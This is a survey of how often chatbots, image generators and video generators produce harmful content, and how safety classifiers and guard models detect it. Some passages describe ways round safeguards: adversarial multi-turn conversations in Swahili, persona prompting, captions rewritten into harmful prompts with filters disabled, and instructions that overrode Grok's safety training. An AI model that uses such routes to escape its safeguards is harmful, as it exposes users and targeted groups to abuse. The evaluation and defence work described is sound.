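About half of the non-toxic prompts led to toxic text at least once in 25 attempts (0.48 for GPT-2), but the share of continuations that were toxic could be much lower. If every non-toxic prompt carried the same risk, GPT-2's rate would be 2.6% per continuation, since 1 − (1 − 0.026)²⁵ is about 0.48. If 48% of the prompts produced toxic text every time and the rest never did, the rate would be 48%. The published measure is compatible with any rate in between.

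With no prompt, CTRL's Wikipedia setting produced clearly less toxic text than the other models, but with prompts its text was almost as toxic as theirs. For 1,225 prompts, all five models produced at least one extremely toxic continuation (a score of 0.9). Many of these prompts were toxic themselves. The harmless ones often contained an opening quotation mark, perhaps because people quoted in news stories and forum posts are often angry.

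*GLaM* (2021), the paper on a Google language model of that name, used the same prompts and found that the toxicity of the model's continuations closely followed that of the prompt. In the human-written sentences, however, Gehman and colleagues found a slight negative correlation (−0.08) between the toxicity of the two halves, so a more toxic first half tended to come with a slightly less toxic second half. Part of this difference comes from how the team sampled the sentences.

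### From continuing sentences to answering requests

The test suits today's chatbots poorly. People mostly ask chatbots for things rather than giving them half a sentence to complete, and developers train chatbots to decline some requests. Toxicity scores also miss much of what matters in a chatbot's replies. A polite message that helps someone harass a colleague would score low, while an explanation of why a slur is offensive might score high because it contains the slur. Even on GPT-2's output, the researchers' judgments had 80% agreement with Perspective's scores, compared with 88% on human writing.

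Most newer tests therefore measure compliance. The tester sends the model harmful requests, such as one for a hateful joke about a religious group, and a person or another model checks each reply against a written policy. The result is the share of replies that break the policy, or the share that do not.

Early open-weight chat models varied widely in how well they avoided toxic text. Stanford HAI cites a 2024 evaluation by Cecchini and colleagues in which Llama 2 7B scored 0.98 out of 1 for avoiding toxicity, while Mistral 7B scored 0.39 and Mixtral 8x7B scored 0.42. The two 7B models are about the same size, so the gap between them probably reflects how their developers trained them.

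### Results for recent models

AILuminate, the MLCommons chatbot benchmark, grades a system "Good" if it gives between half and one and a half times as many violating responses as the reference system, "Very Good" if it gives fewer than half as many, and "Excellent" if fewer than 0.1% of its responses are violations.

Stanford HAI reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral Large got "Very Good" grades when MLCommons tested them with external safety filters. Gemma 2 9B, Phi 3.5 MoE and Phi 4 got the same grade without filters, so the two groups are not directly comparable. All six models date from 2024, and their makers have since replaced them.

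HELM Safety, a set of five tests, has been run on newer models such as GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro. Most models from 2024 and 2025 score between 0.90 and 0.98 out of 1. Stanford HAI warns that the tests may no longer be precise enough to tell the leading models apart. Each score is an average across the tests, including one for social bias and one for refusing harmless requests, so a score of 0.95 doesn't mean that 5% of replies were harmful.

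In a trial version of MLCommons' jailbreak benchmark, nearly every system scored worse under deliberate attack, some by a full grade or more.

Developers' own system cards cover newer models, but they are hard to compare. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026), the company's older standard tests had become "relatively saturated", meaning that models had little room left to improve. OpenAI now uses conversations based on difficult cases from real use, chosen because existing models did not yet handle them well. GPT-6 Astra did as well as or better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, across these safety tests. Its score for hate on prompts that combined text with images was slightly lower than Sol's, but the difference was not statistically significant.

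OpenAI ran the main tests without the filters that surround the model in its products, so users should see fewer failures than the scores suggest. It separately tested sexual content for users under 18, who get stricter rules than adults, and found an improvement there too.

Anthropic reported in July 2026 that Claude Opus 5 gave harmless responses to a high share of single harmful requests and performed about as well overall as Claude Opus 4.8. It described its September results for Claude Mythos 5.1 as "mixed" compared with those for Mythos 5, so a newer model is not always safer in every respect.

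Google's November 2025 model card for Gemini 3 Pro reported how safety scores had changed from Gemini 2.5 Pro but not the underlying rates, so readers could not tell how often the model produced prohibited text. Stanford HAI finds that nearly all leading developers publish results on capability tests, but few publish results on shared benchmarks for responsible AI.

### What does "99% safe" mean?

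An average safety rate can hide a high failure rate in one category. Suppose a developer sends a model 12,000 harmful requests, 1,000 in each of 12 categories, and reports that 99% of the replies were safe. The other 120 replies were unsafe. If these were spread evenly across the categories, the model failed on 1% of the requests for hateful text, but if they were all in the hate category, it failed on 12%.

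Small samples add uncertainty. If a model produces hateful text for 10 of 1,000 requests, chance alone means its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 1.8%. Another model that did so for 15 of 1,000 would not be clearly worse.

The evaluator's mistakes matter more when failures are rare. If 2% of a model's replies are unsafe but the evaluator misses half of them, the model will be reported as 99% safe. An evaluator that wrongly flags 1% of safe replies could also make a perfect model look 99% safe.

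The score also usually describes one reply per request, while a real user can try again. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of producing an unsafe reply, a user who tries 25 times has a 22% chance of getting at least one. The repeated sampling in *RealToxicityPrompts* is therefore still useful, even though its prompts are out of date.

Most people never ask for harmful text, so a 99% safety score does not mean that 1% of ordinary conversations contain it. But a low rate can be too high for a product. *GLaM* makes this point about text suggestions, where even one toxic suggestion in 100 would probably be a serious problem.

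### Where ordinary use still causes failures

A test with one request and one reply can't show what happens in a long conversation. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations because parts of the model's safety training might degrade. A user might also mention a grudge, then a weapon, then a particular person, with no single message alarming enough to trigger a refusal. OpenAI now tests conversations about self-harm and violence in which the danger is clear only from the whole exchange, and reports large gains for GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 behaved similarly to Opus 4.8 over several turns, but that its replies tended to be longer and more detailed than was desirable.

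Giving a chatbot a persona can also change what it writes. Many apps tell the model to play a character, and users do the same for fun. In *Toxicity in ChatGPT* (2023), Deshpande, Murahari and colleagues assigned ChatGPT 90 personas and scored its replies with Perspective API. Toxicity rose by up to six times, depending on the persona. Developers have retrained their models many times since, so that figure is unlikely to hold today. The study still shows that test results for the default chatbot may not apply to an app built on it.

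#### Languages other than English

Developers often cite multilingual tests as evidence that a model is safe in many languages. In an August 2026 audit of 20 such datasets, Onuoha and colleagues found no material on self-harm or sexual content originally written in Hausa or Swahili. These datasets are therefore a poor way to test how well a model handles sexual requests in Hausa.

Several datasets were also less reliable than their descriptions suggested. Some text that creators presented as the work of native speakers was machine-translated from English. In one project, the Swahili text easily met the project's own quality threshold, but part of the Hausa text did not. The project used the same translation process for both languages, so the gap can't come from a more careful process for Swahili.

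The audit cites two studies that tested models, though it tested none itself. In 2023, Deng and colleagues got unsafe replies to about 83% of adversarial requests in Swahili. Marx and Dunaiski repeated the test on commercial models in 2026 and found that developers had largely fixed this weakness. But in longer adversarial conversations, the models still gave harmful responses 42% to 71% of the time, depending on model and language. These rates come from deliberate attempts to elicit harmful text, so a Swahili speaker asking ordinary questions would see far fewer failures.

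Onuoha and colleagues suggest that developers fixed the problem that was easy to measure but not the one that lacks good test data. The pattern is consistent with this explanation, but the audit can't establish the cause, because long conversations are difficult in English too. Marx and Dunaiski also found that translation quality was the main factor behind the remaining differences between languages. A low failure rate in Hausa could therefore mean either that the model refused or that it did not understand a badly translated request.

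#### Bias in polite text

Language models can show bias without producing hateful words. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024), Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues gave language models matched texts in African American English and Standard American English and asked about the writer, without mentioning race. The models linked the African American English texts with less prestigious jobs and more negative traits. When asked to sentence defendants in a hypothetical murder trial, the models chose death for 27.7% of those who spoke African American English and 22.8% of those who spoke Standard American English.

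When asked directly about Black people, the newer models in the study mostly described them positively. Training had made the models' explicit statements more favourable without removing the association with dialect. Neither a toxicity classifier nor a test that counts refusals would find anything wrong with these answers. To detect the bias, a researcher has to compare many answers to inputs that differ only in dialect.

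### Grok's antisemitic posts

On 8 July 2025, Grok's public account on X praised Adolf Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks about people with Jewish surnames. xAI deleted posts, and apologised four days later. It blamed an update to the software around the language model, not the model itself. For 16 hours, the update had given Grok old instructions to be blunt, not to worry about offending people who were "politically correct", and to match the tone of the post it was answering. According to xAI, this made Grok echo extremist posts by users.

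That explanation is plausible, since *GLaM* found that language models tend to follow the tone of the text they are given. But it comes from the company itself, and it does not explain why a few lines of instructions were enough to overcome the model's safety training. A benchmark run without those instructions could have missed the problem, so developers need to test the finished product and test it again whenever they change its instructions.

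The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), a US organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, published a broader test in January 2026. Between August and October 2025, it held more than 25,000 chats with six models about anti-Jewish, anti-Zionist and extremist claims. It asked the models whether they agreed with a claim, for arguments on both sides, or for help with persuasive material, and some prompts included images and documents. On a scale from 0 to 100, Claude scored highest with 80 and Grok lowest with 21.

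The ADL scored models partly on whether they recognised and rebutted harmful claims, so a model could lose points for a neutral summary. Grok's score therefore doesn't mean that 79% of its replies were antisemitic. The ADL also used its own definitions, and people disagree about when criticism of Israel or Zionism becomes antisemitic. For these reasons, the scores for anti-Jewish and extremist claims are better evidence of hateful output than the overall ranking.

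## How often do image and video generators produce unsafe material?

Open-weight image generators running without filters often produce harmful images when asked to. In a detailed test from October 2026, between a third and nine tenths of the images were unsafe, depending on the kind of harm requested. When the same generators were given ordinary news captions, no kind of harm appeared in more than about 3% of the images. These rates don't describe commercial services, which add filters. The evidence on video is more limited and mostly concerns models from 2024 and 2025.

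### Early measurements

In *Safe Latent Diffusion*, Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022) built I2P, an early set of 4,703 prompts that researchers still use. They took the prompts from Lexica, a website that stores prompts people have given to the open-weight image generator Stable Diffusion. They searched it with 26 keywords and phrases covering seven kinds of harm, and kept the prompts behind up to 250 images for each search term. They then made ten images per prompt with Stable Diffusion 1.4, without any safety measures, and counted an image as inappropriate if either of two classifiers flagged it.

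The classifiers flagged 39% of the images, ranging from 34% for harassment and illegal activity to 52% for shocking content. The true rate was probably lower, because the classifiers wrongly flag about 9% of harmless images, by the team's estimate. Correcting for that error alone would give about 33%.

Perspective API rated only 1.5% of the prompts as toxic, so a filter that searches for abusive language would have passed nearly all of them. But the prompts aren't typical of ordinary use, because the team found them by searching for images that resembled harmful keywords.

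A year later, in *Unsafe Diffusion*, Qu and colleagues reported a much lower figure. They ran four sets of prompts through four generators, and 14.56% of the images were unsafe. Some of the prompts came from Lexica and others from the anonymous message board 4chan. The drop from 39% to 15% doesn't show that generators had improved, because the two teams used different prompts, models and definitions of harm.

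### News captions rewritten as harmful prompts

Giakoumoglou and colleagues relied on people instead of classifiers to judge the images. Their test worked as follows:

1. The team took captions from a dataset of real news photographs.
2. An open-weight language model rewrote the captions as prompts for gore, sexually explicit content, hate speech, harmful stereotypes or self-harm.
3. Five open-weight generators made images from the original captions and from the rewritten ones, with their external safety filters switched off.
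4. Eight people rated a sample of 1,500 images for all five kinds of harm and for realism. The sample had 250 images for each kind of rewritten prompt and 250 for the original captions.

The language model runs on a consumer graphics card and the method takes no special skill, so the test simulates someone who wants to make harmful pictures in bulk.

The table shows how many images contained the kind of harm that the prompt asked for:

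| Prompts for | Mild or worse | Moderate or worse | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gore | 89.2% | 85.2% | 46.8% |
| Sexually explicit content | 47.6% | 38.4% | 6.0% |
| Hate speech | 46.0% | 27.6% | 20.4% |
| Harmful stereotypes | 43.6% | 32.0% | 4.4% |
| Self-harm | 34.5% | 22.9% | 15.7% |

Giakoumoglou and colleagues use the first column as their main result. Sexual and hate prompts have similar rates in that column, but hate prompts led to extreme content more than three times as often as sexual prompts did.

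The images generated from self-harm prompts were more disturbing than the self-harm figure indicates. Many showed general bloodshed, and 71.9% contained violence or gore. At least half of these violent images were not rated as showing self-harm.

#### Differences between generators

Two of the five generators, AbsoluteReality and Juggernaut-XL, are community versions: users retrained a standard model and advertise the result as able to make sexual images. The other three are standard models from their original developers. The table counts mild cases as unsafe:

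| Prompts for | AbsoluteReality (community) | Juggernaut-XL (community) | FLUX.1-dev | Stable Diffusion 3.5 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gore | 84% | 96% | 94% | 98% | 74% |
| Sexually explicit content | 54% | 50% | 66% | 36% | 32% |
| Hate speech | 32% | 36% | 62% | 70% | 28% |
| Harmful stereotypes | 46% | 40% | 36% | 66% | 34% |
| Self-harm | 4% | 28% | 60% | 58% | 22% |

None of the community versions had the highest rate in any category. FLUX.1-dev had the highest rate of sexual content, although the paper's abstract describes the community versions as particularly prone to it. Each rate comes from only 50 images, so a measured rate of 50% could plausibly reflect a true rate from about 36% to 64%.

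Comparing a community version with the model it came from is a better way to see what retraining does. Juggernaut-XL, a retrained SDXL, had a higher rate than SDXL for all five kinds of prompt, but only the gap for gore is clearly too large to be chance. The study did not include Stable Diffusion 1.5, the model behind AbsoluteReality, so it can't show how retraining changed that model.

An automated count gives the abstract's statement some support. The team ran OpenAI's moderation tool on the full set of images, and for sexual prompts it flagged 46% of AbsoluteReality's images, 33% of Juggernaut-XL's and 10% to 11% of each standard model's. But in the sample rated by people, the tool missed about 70% of the sexual images. It may also recognise some generators' styles better than others, since it flagged only 10% of FLUX.1-dev's images, while the raters judged 66% of the FLUX.1-dev images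 in their sample to be sexual.

SDXL had the lowest rate of unsafe images in every category except self-harm. This may be partly because it is worse at drawing what users ask for. SDXL scored lowest for all five kinds of harmful prompt on ImageReward, an automated measure that combines image quality with how well a picture matches its prompt. Stable Diffusion 3.5, which had the highest rates for gore, hate and stereotypes, scored highest for all five.

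Harmful images also varied in how real they looked. Raters found 30.9% of FLUX.1-dev's harmful images clearly realistic, compared with 11.1% of Juggernaut-XL's and 1.7% of Stable Diffusion 3.5's. Realism matters a great deal for fake news photographs and sexual images of real people, but less for hateful images, since a cartoon can demean a group as effectively as a photograph.

#### Filtered services

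This test can't show how often a commercial service would give users such pictures, because the team deliberately left out the filters, which did most of the blocking of sexual prompts in OpenAI's test of ChatGPT Images. The results apply directly to people who download an open-weight model and run it themselves. All the prompts were in English, so rates in other languages could differ.

### Have newer generators become safer?

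For *T2ISafety*, Li and colleagues tested 15 generators with 1,787 prompts from the benchmark's six "toxicity" tasks, which include sexual content, hate and violence. A classifier trained on their own labelled images rated 50% to 65% of the output as safe for 13 of the generators, 83% for SDXL and 36% for Vila-u.

The Stable Diffusion family shows no steady improvement from one version to the next. The privacy column covers pictures of public figures, identity documents and copyrighted characters or brands:

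| Generator | Safe images, toxicity | Safe images, privacy |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 57% | 48% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 53% | 56% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 59% | 45% |
| SDXL | 83% | 67% |
| SDXL-Turbo | 51% | 52% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 60% | 34% |

The classifier makes mistakes, so differences of a few points mean little. The gap between SDXL and SDXL-Turbo, a faster version of the same model, is much larger. Li and colleagues don't explain it, but it is a good reason to test every version of a model separately. SDXL also did well in the study by Giakoumoglou and colleagues, so its low rates probably don't depend on one set of prompts.

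Rates also varied widely by kind of harm. With Stable Diffusion 1.5, 61% of the images from sexual prompts were unsafe, compared with 21% of those from prompts about illegal activity.

Li and colleagues separately scored skewed representation, with 0 meaning equal shares. All 15 generators scored higher for race than for gender or age. Race scores ranged from 0.20 for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium to 0.83 for Pixart-α.

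### Pictures that are worse than their prompts

The tests so far mostly concern users who want harmful pictures. Hao, Srinivasan and colleagues (2024), in *Harm Amplification in Text-to-Image Models*, studied people who get something worse than they asked for. They define harm amplification as a case in which

*H*(image) > *H*(prompt) + τ

Here *H* is a harm score and τ is a margin that the developer chooses. Stable Diffusion 2.1 amplified harm when it made a blood-spattered picture from a prompt about a person venting frustration. A violent picture made from an equally violent prompt does not count as amplification.

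The difficulty is that a score of 0.4 from a text classifier may not mean the same as 0.4 from an image classifier. Hao and colleagues tried three ways to compare a prompt with its picture:

- **Similar prompts:** Sort prompts into five bands by harm score. Flag a picture if its own score is higher than that of about 95% of the pictures made from prompts in the same band.
- **Matching bands:** Sort the scores of prompts and pictures into the same five bands. Flag a picture if it falls in a higher band than its prompt.
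- **Closeness to harmful words:** Use CLIP, a model that represents text and pictures in the same mathematical space. Flag a picture if it is much closer than its prompt to words associated with the harm.

The 1,125 pairs of prompts and pictures used to check the methods came from a public competition to find failures in image generators. Five or six trained raters had judged each prompt and picture separately.

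| Method | Precision, sexual | Recall, sexual | Precision, violence | Recall, violence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar prompts | 0.86 | 0.99 | 0.46 | 0.83 |
| Matching bands | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| Closeness to harmful words | 0.59 | 0.92 | 0.32 | 0.57 |

The first two methods work well for sexual content, but none of the methods is reliable for violence. The raters' judgments are also a fragile standard. A prompt and its picture counted as amplification if a larger share of raters called the picture harmful than called the prompt harmful, so one rater out of five could determine the result.

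The method based on similar prompts can't estimate how common amplification is, because its threshold flags roughly the worst 5% of pictures in each band, however safe or unsafe the generator is. The method is better suited to finding cases for people to inspect.

In the competition data, generators sexualised women beyond what the prompt asked for significantly more often than they did men, while amplification of violence did not differ significantly by gender. In another example, a prompt that described only a Black gay man produced a shirtless man. Changing the race in the prompt made little difference, but changing the sexual orientation reduced the sexualisation. This example is weak evidence of a general pattern because it involved only one prompt.

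Schramowski and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion produced nudity more often for some nationalities than for others. They generated 100 images for each of 50 countries, using a prompt made up of the nationality and the word "body". On average, 35% of the images showed explicit nudity, but for Japan the figure was over 75%. The training data had a similar skew. Of the 100 training images closest to "Japanese body", 90% were explicit, compared with an average of 22% across the 50 countries.

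Harmless prompts seldom led to unsafe images in the experiment by Friedrich and colleagues, but developers still need to test prompts about particular groups separately because of biases involving those groups.

### Offensive words inside pictures

The words in an image can be the only unsafe part of it. A generator may draw an ordinary street scene with a slur on a shop sign, and a classifier that looks for weapons or nudity would miss the slur.

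Giakoumoglou and colleagues found hateful images whose meaning depended partly on written text. The text was sometimes misspelled or distorted in ways that people can often still read but a moderation tool may not recognise. They did not count these images separately, so their 46.0% figure for hate prompts combines written abuse with hateful symbols and scenes. The problem is likely to grow as generators get better at drawing legible text.

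### Video: harm in the sequence

A video can be harmful even if every frame is acceptable, so a filter that checks frames one at a time can miss the harm. *T2VSafetyBench* (Miao, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a billboard that displays the first half of a swear word and then the second. The paper distinguishes three ways such harm can arise: a series of movements may form a harmful act, one thing may turn into another in a way that demeans someone, or separate elements such as subtitles may become harmful in combination.

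Miao and colleagues tested nine video generators on 689 prompts covering 14 kinds of risk. Each generator made one video per prompt, and at least three volunteers watched each video in full. The first column below gives the published average for all 14 kinds. The second gives the average of the published rates for the five kinds of sexual, violent and disturbing content, and the third does the same for the three kinds in which the harm comes from the sequence of frames.

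| Generator | All 14 risks | Sexual, violent and disturbing | Harm in the sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Sora | 62% | 69% | 66% |
| Pika | 51% | 59% | 45% |
| Stable Video Diffusion | 51% | 36% | 42% |
| Ying | 41% | 28% | 51% |
| Luma | 39% | 37% | 32% |
| Gen3 | 38% | 23% | 33% |
| Vidu | 35% | 31% | 47% |
| Kling | 27% | 26% | 28% |
| Open-Sora-Plan | 19% | 23% | 12% |

The overall averages are a poor guide to harmful content because the 14 risks they cover include trademarks and the likenesses of public figures. Gen3 looks worse than Kling overall but slightly better on sexual, violent and disturbing content. Gen3 and Stable Video Diffusion produced no unsafe videos from prompts for explicit sexual content, and Miao and colleagues attribute this to filters that check the finished video. Open-Sora, which had no such filter, produced unsafe videos for 45% of those prompts.

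Open-Sora-Plan had the lowest overall rate of unsafe videos because it often failed to generate what the prompt described. Miao and colleagues conclude that risks will increase as video models improve. That is plausible for a model without filters, but a company can improve its filters along with its model.

In the second early study, *Towards Understanding Unsafe Video Generation* (2025), Pang, Xiong and colleagues fed the I2P prompts and those from *Unsafe Diffusion* to open-source video generators. They started with 5,607 videos and kept 2,112 after removing duplicates and poor-quality results. They recruited 600 people online to judge the videos and excluded 197 who failed an attention check. From the remaining 403 people's answers, they identified 937 videos as unsafe.

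Unsafe videos made up 44% of the videos people rated but only 17% of those the team started with. Neither figure is a reliable failure rate, because the team discarded so many videos before anyone rated them. The definition of "unsafe" was also broad. Pang and colleagues put 590 videos in a category called "distorted/weird", which may reflect the weakness of the generators as much as harm. Both studies are best treated as baselines for older models.

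#### Commercial services in 2025

ADL's *Innovative AI Video Generators Produce Antisemitic, Hateful and Violent Outputs* reports a test of four commercial systems between August and October 2025. Analysts wrote 50 prompts with antisemitic, extremist or violent themes, some of them overt and others in coded language, and counted refusals:

| System | Prompts refused, out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Sora 2 (OpenAI) | 30 |
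| Veo 3 (Google) | 10 |
| Character-3 (Hedra) | 2 |
| Sora 1 (OpenAI) | 0 |

The gap between Sora 2 and Veo 3 is too large to be chance, even with only 50 prompts. The improvement from Sora 1 to Sora 2 shows that a newer and more capable system can refuse more prompts. However, ADL had shared several prompts with OpenAI after testing Sora earlier in the year, and Sora 2 refused them. Some of the improvement may be specific to those prompts, and new ones would give a fairer comparison.

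These counts also do not show what share of the videos were harmful, because ADL did not rate how harmful each video was and some videos matched their prompts poorly. In several cases, recognising the harm required specialist knowledge. For example, all four systems made a cartoon of a child whose shirt praised a violent extremist network by its number, which most viewers would not recognise. ADL recommends that companies work with outside experts who track such codes.

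Researchers have since extended testing to other kinds of input and output. *SafeGen-Bench* (2026) covers systems that make video from a picture and a text prompt, which matters because the picture could be a photograph of a real person. *Multi2AV-Safety* (2026) covers systems that generate sound together with video. Veo 3 and Sora 2 can produce speech, so a clip can look harmless and still have a slur in its soundtrack.

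## How do classifiers detect harmful text?

The simplest way to detect harmful text is to search it for banned words. Newer methods use models that classify the whole text, and in independent tests the best of them catch more than 90% of clearly harmful text. They still miss a lot of hate that contains no abusive words, and their scores often don't accurately reflect how likely they are to be right.

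### From word lists to Perspective API

A word list is fast and takes little computing power, and anyone can see why it blocked a text. But it matches words, not meaning, so a list that contains a slur will block a victim's account of being called that slur and let through a polite complaint about having Black doctors.

Trained classifiers learn from examples instead. People label a large number of comments, and a neural network learns which patterns of words go with each label. The best known is Perspective API, which Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched in 2017. It was free, gave a score in about a tenth of a second and covered 18 languages. At its peak, it processed 500 million requests a day. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) found 241 papers that use or study it.

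According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will stay active only until 31 December 2026, and Jigsaw won't offer direct help with moving to another tool.

Perspective fixed the worst fault of word lists, but Hartmann and colleagues describe several other faults in Perspective itself. It scores each text in isolation, so a sentence gets the same score whether it is a joke between friends or a message to a stranger. It also ignores everything after the first 501 characters. Mendu and colleagues avoided that limit by splitting web pages into 500-character pieces, but a researcher who submitted whole pages would get scores for only their openings.

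Jigsaw also retrained the classifier without giving researchers version numbers. When one team rescored the *RealToxicityPrompts* prompts with a later version, the number labelled toxic fell by 49%. Toxicity rates from different years are therefore comparable only if someone has rescored the texts with the same version, and nobody will be able to rescore texts after December. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text, which preserve old results but don't cover new text.

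When developers use Perspective both to filter training data and to grade the finished model, any kind of hate that Perspective misses stays in the training data and is not counted in the model's output.

### Separate scores for separate harms

Perspective's six attributes, which include insults, threats and profanity, don't cover self-harm or assistance with crimes. OpenAI's moderation classifier has separate categories for these, so a developer can treat a suicidal message differently from a hateful one.

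Papers usually compare such tools by F1, which combines precision and recall in one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A filter with a precision of 67% and a recall of 80% has an F1 of 73%. F1 is low if either precision or recall is low, so a filter can't get a high F1 by flagging everything in a mostly harmless set.

*ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested both tools on the same public benchmarks. On OpenAI's own moderation dataset, OpenAI's classifier had an F1 of 79% and Perspective had 71%. Averaged over six sets of prompts, they scored only 37% and 32%, while classifiers built on language models scored between 68% and 86%. Much of this gap probably comes from requests that are harmful but not abusive, such as a polite request for help with a crime.

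### How a guard model works

Guard models, the safety classifiers built on language models, began with Meta's Llama Guard in 2023. A check works like this:

1. The software joins the policy, the conversation and an instruction to classify one part of it into a single text.
2. The model calculates probabilities for the next token, as any language model does.
3. The verdict is "safe" or "unsafe", whichever is more probable.
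4. If the verdict is "unsafe", the model also writes the category of the policy that the text violates.

The probabilities in step 2 also provide a score:

score = *P*(unsafe) / (*P*(unsafe) + *P*(safe))

If the model gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.60 and "safe" 0.20, the score is 0.75. A developer can then set a threshold for this score.

Guard models do two different jobs. Prompt moderation judges the user's request, and response moderation judges the reply. The verdicts can differ:

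| User's request | Chatbot's reply | Request | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hateful joke about a religious group | Declines and explains why | Unsafe | Safe |
| The history of a conflict between two groups | Repeats demeaning claims about one of them | Safe | Unsafe |

A filter that checked only requests would miss the failure in the second row. A guard model can also label a harmless reply as harmful because the request was harmful. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) found that this effect changed about 30% of decisions for WildGuard and several other guard models. Models with separate instructions for requests and replies largely avoided the problem.

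### New designs in 2025 and 2026

#### Reasoning about the user's own policy

Most guard models learn their developer's categories during training, which is inconvenient for a company with different rules. In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight models trained to apply a policy the user supplies. Users provide their own categories, definitions and thresholds, according to OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), so a gaming forum could change its rule on insults by editing a paragraph of its policy. The models write out their reasoning before giving a verdict.

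OpenAI tested the models by giving them several policies at once and counting an answer as correct only if every verdict was right. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports that the larger model succeeded on 46.3% of texts, compared with 43.2% for GPT-5 in its reasoning mode. Accuracy on each policy can be much higher than these scores. For example, a model that was right 86% of the time on each of five independent policies would get all five right only 47% of the time.

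OpenAI says a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate than a reasoning model. Writing out the reasoning is also slow and expensive. For its own products, OpenAI uses smaller classifiers to choose which content its internal reasoning model examines. The written reasoning can also contain errors, including rules that aren't in the policy, so moderators can't rely on it as an explanation.

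#### Hidden reasoning steps

CoLaGuard is a classifier that reasons without writing out its steps. To build it, Sai, Wen and Chen (2026), in *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning*, first trained a model to write its reasons step by step. They then replaced the written steps, one at a time, with internal calculations whose results go straight back into the network. The finished model performs six of these hidden steps before classifying the text.

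The 8-billion-parameter version had an average F1 of 84.2% on five sets of prompts, compared with 84.4% for GuardReasoner, a model of the same size that writes out its reasons. It was also 12.9 times faster, but it gives moderators no written explanation of why it blocked a message.

#### One pass through a small encoder

GLiGuard is much smaller, with 0.3 billion parameters. It is an encoder, a network that processes a whole text at once and produces scores instead of writing an answer token by token. The software puts the names of the possible labels in front of the text and the network scores all of them together, so it can check a request for 14 kinds of harm and 11 kinds of jailbreak in one pass.

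#### Which label explains the text better?

An ordinary guard model is trained to predict one word, "safe" or "unsafe", and can learn to rely on a few suspicious phrases. Lek and colleagues found that some guard models' scores jumped when "credit card details" appeared, and that moving the phrase could reverse the classification.

Their own model, LLaDA-Guard, works the other way round. It hides some of the words in the text and calculates how well it can predict them, first on the assumption that the text is unsafe and then on the assumption that it is safe. The score is the difference:

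*s* = log *P*(text | unsafe) − log *P*(text | safe)

A positive score means "unsafe". The formula 1 / (1 + *e*⁻ˢ) turns the score into a probability, so a score of 1.4 becomes 0.80. In normal use, LLaDA-Guard hides 15% of the words and averages the results over three random selections of hidden words under each label.

Its average F1 across six benchmarks was 84.9%, practically the same as WildGuard's 84.8%. Its main advantage is that its scores were closer to the true probability of harm than those of the other leading guard models.

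### Accuracy, speed and size

Zaratiana and colleagues, who developed GLiGuard, compared it with six larger guard models on five sets of prompts and four sets of responses. They measured speed for only some of the models, here on texts of 64 tokens:

| Model | Parameters (billions) | F1, prompts | F1, responses | Time per check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLiGuard | 0.3 | 87.7% | 82.7% | 26 ms |
| WildGuard | 7 | 88.0% | 82.4% | – |
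| PolyGuard-Qwen | 7 | 89.4% | 69.3% | – |
| Qwen3Guard | 8 | 88.7% | 84.1% | 426 ms |
| NemoGuard | 8 | 84.6% | 75.9% | – |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12 | 82.5% | 70.8% | – |
| ShieldGemma | 27 | 69.6% | 66.5% | 85 ms |

A model's size doesn't reliably predict its accuracy or speed. The largest model had the lowest F1 in both columns. ShieldGemma is faster than the much smaller Qwen3Guard because it outputs only "Yes" or "No", while Qwen3Guard outputs a longer answer.

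GLiGuard scored below its average on responses from XSTest, a benchmark that includes harmless requests resembling harmful ones. Its F1 there was 74%, compared with 95% for WildGuard. Zaratiana and colleagues say they still need to make GLiGuard less sensitive to harmless trigger words.

Scores from different papers are much less comparable than they look. Zaratiana and colleagues measured an F1 of 42.5% for Llama Guard 4 on responses from the SafeRLHF dataset, while Lek and colleagues measured 87.6%. The two teams may have drawn different samples or calculated F1 differently. Developers choosing between models can compare them more reliably using scores from a single study.

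Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026), none of whom sells a guard model, compared 33 systems from 17 developers in *BELLS-O*. These included specialised guard models and general models, such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, that they instructed to look for harm. The best systems of both kinds detected 93% to 96% of harmful texts with few false alarms. Guard models were typically about five times faster, which makes them the better choice for ordinary filtering. General models were usually better at detecting jailbreaks.

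The detection rates are high partly because Waibl and colleagues left out borderline cases, which made the test easier. They also left hate speech out of the response test. Most of their hate prompts were statements, and chatbots tended to agree with them without adding anything new. The response results therefore don't show how well these systems detect hate speech that a chatbot writes.

### What classifiers miss

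#### Hate without abusive words

Implicit hate is hard to detect, even for models that take the whole text into account. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which GPT-4o often misread hateful metaphors, and ShieldGemma and Llama Guard often classified them as harmless.

Some implicit hate is easier to detect than the rest. *Sledgehammer or Scalpel?* (2026) distinguishes coded expressions whose hateful meaning is already widely known from those that depend on context. A simple classifier can learn the widely known ones. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a study of hate speech in Bangla, lists a comment that translates as "Nowadays everyone is a leader". A classifier given only this sentence has little chance of recognising it as an attack.

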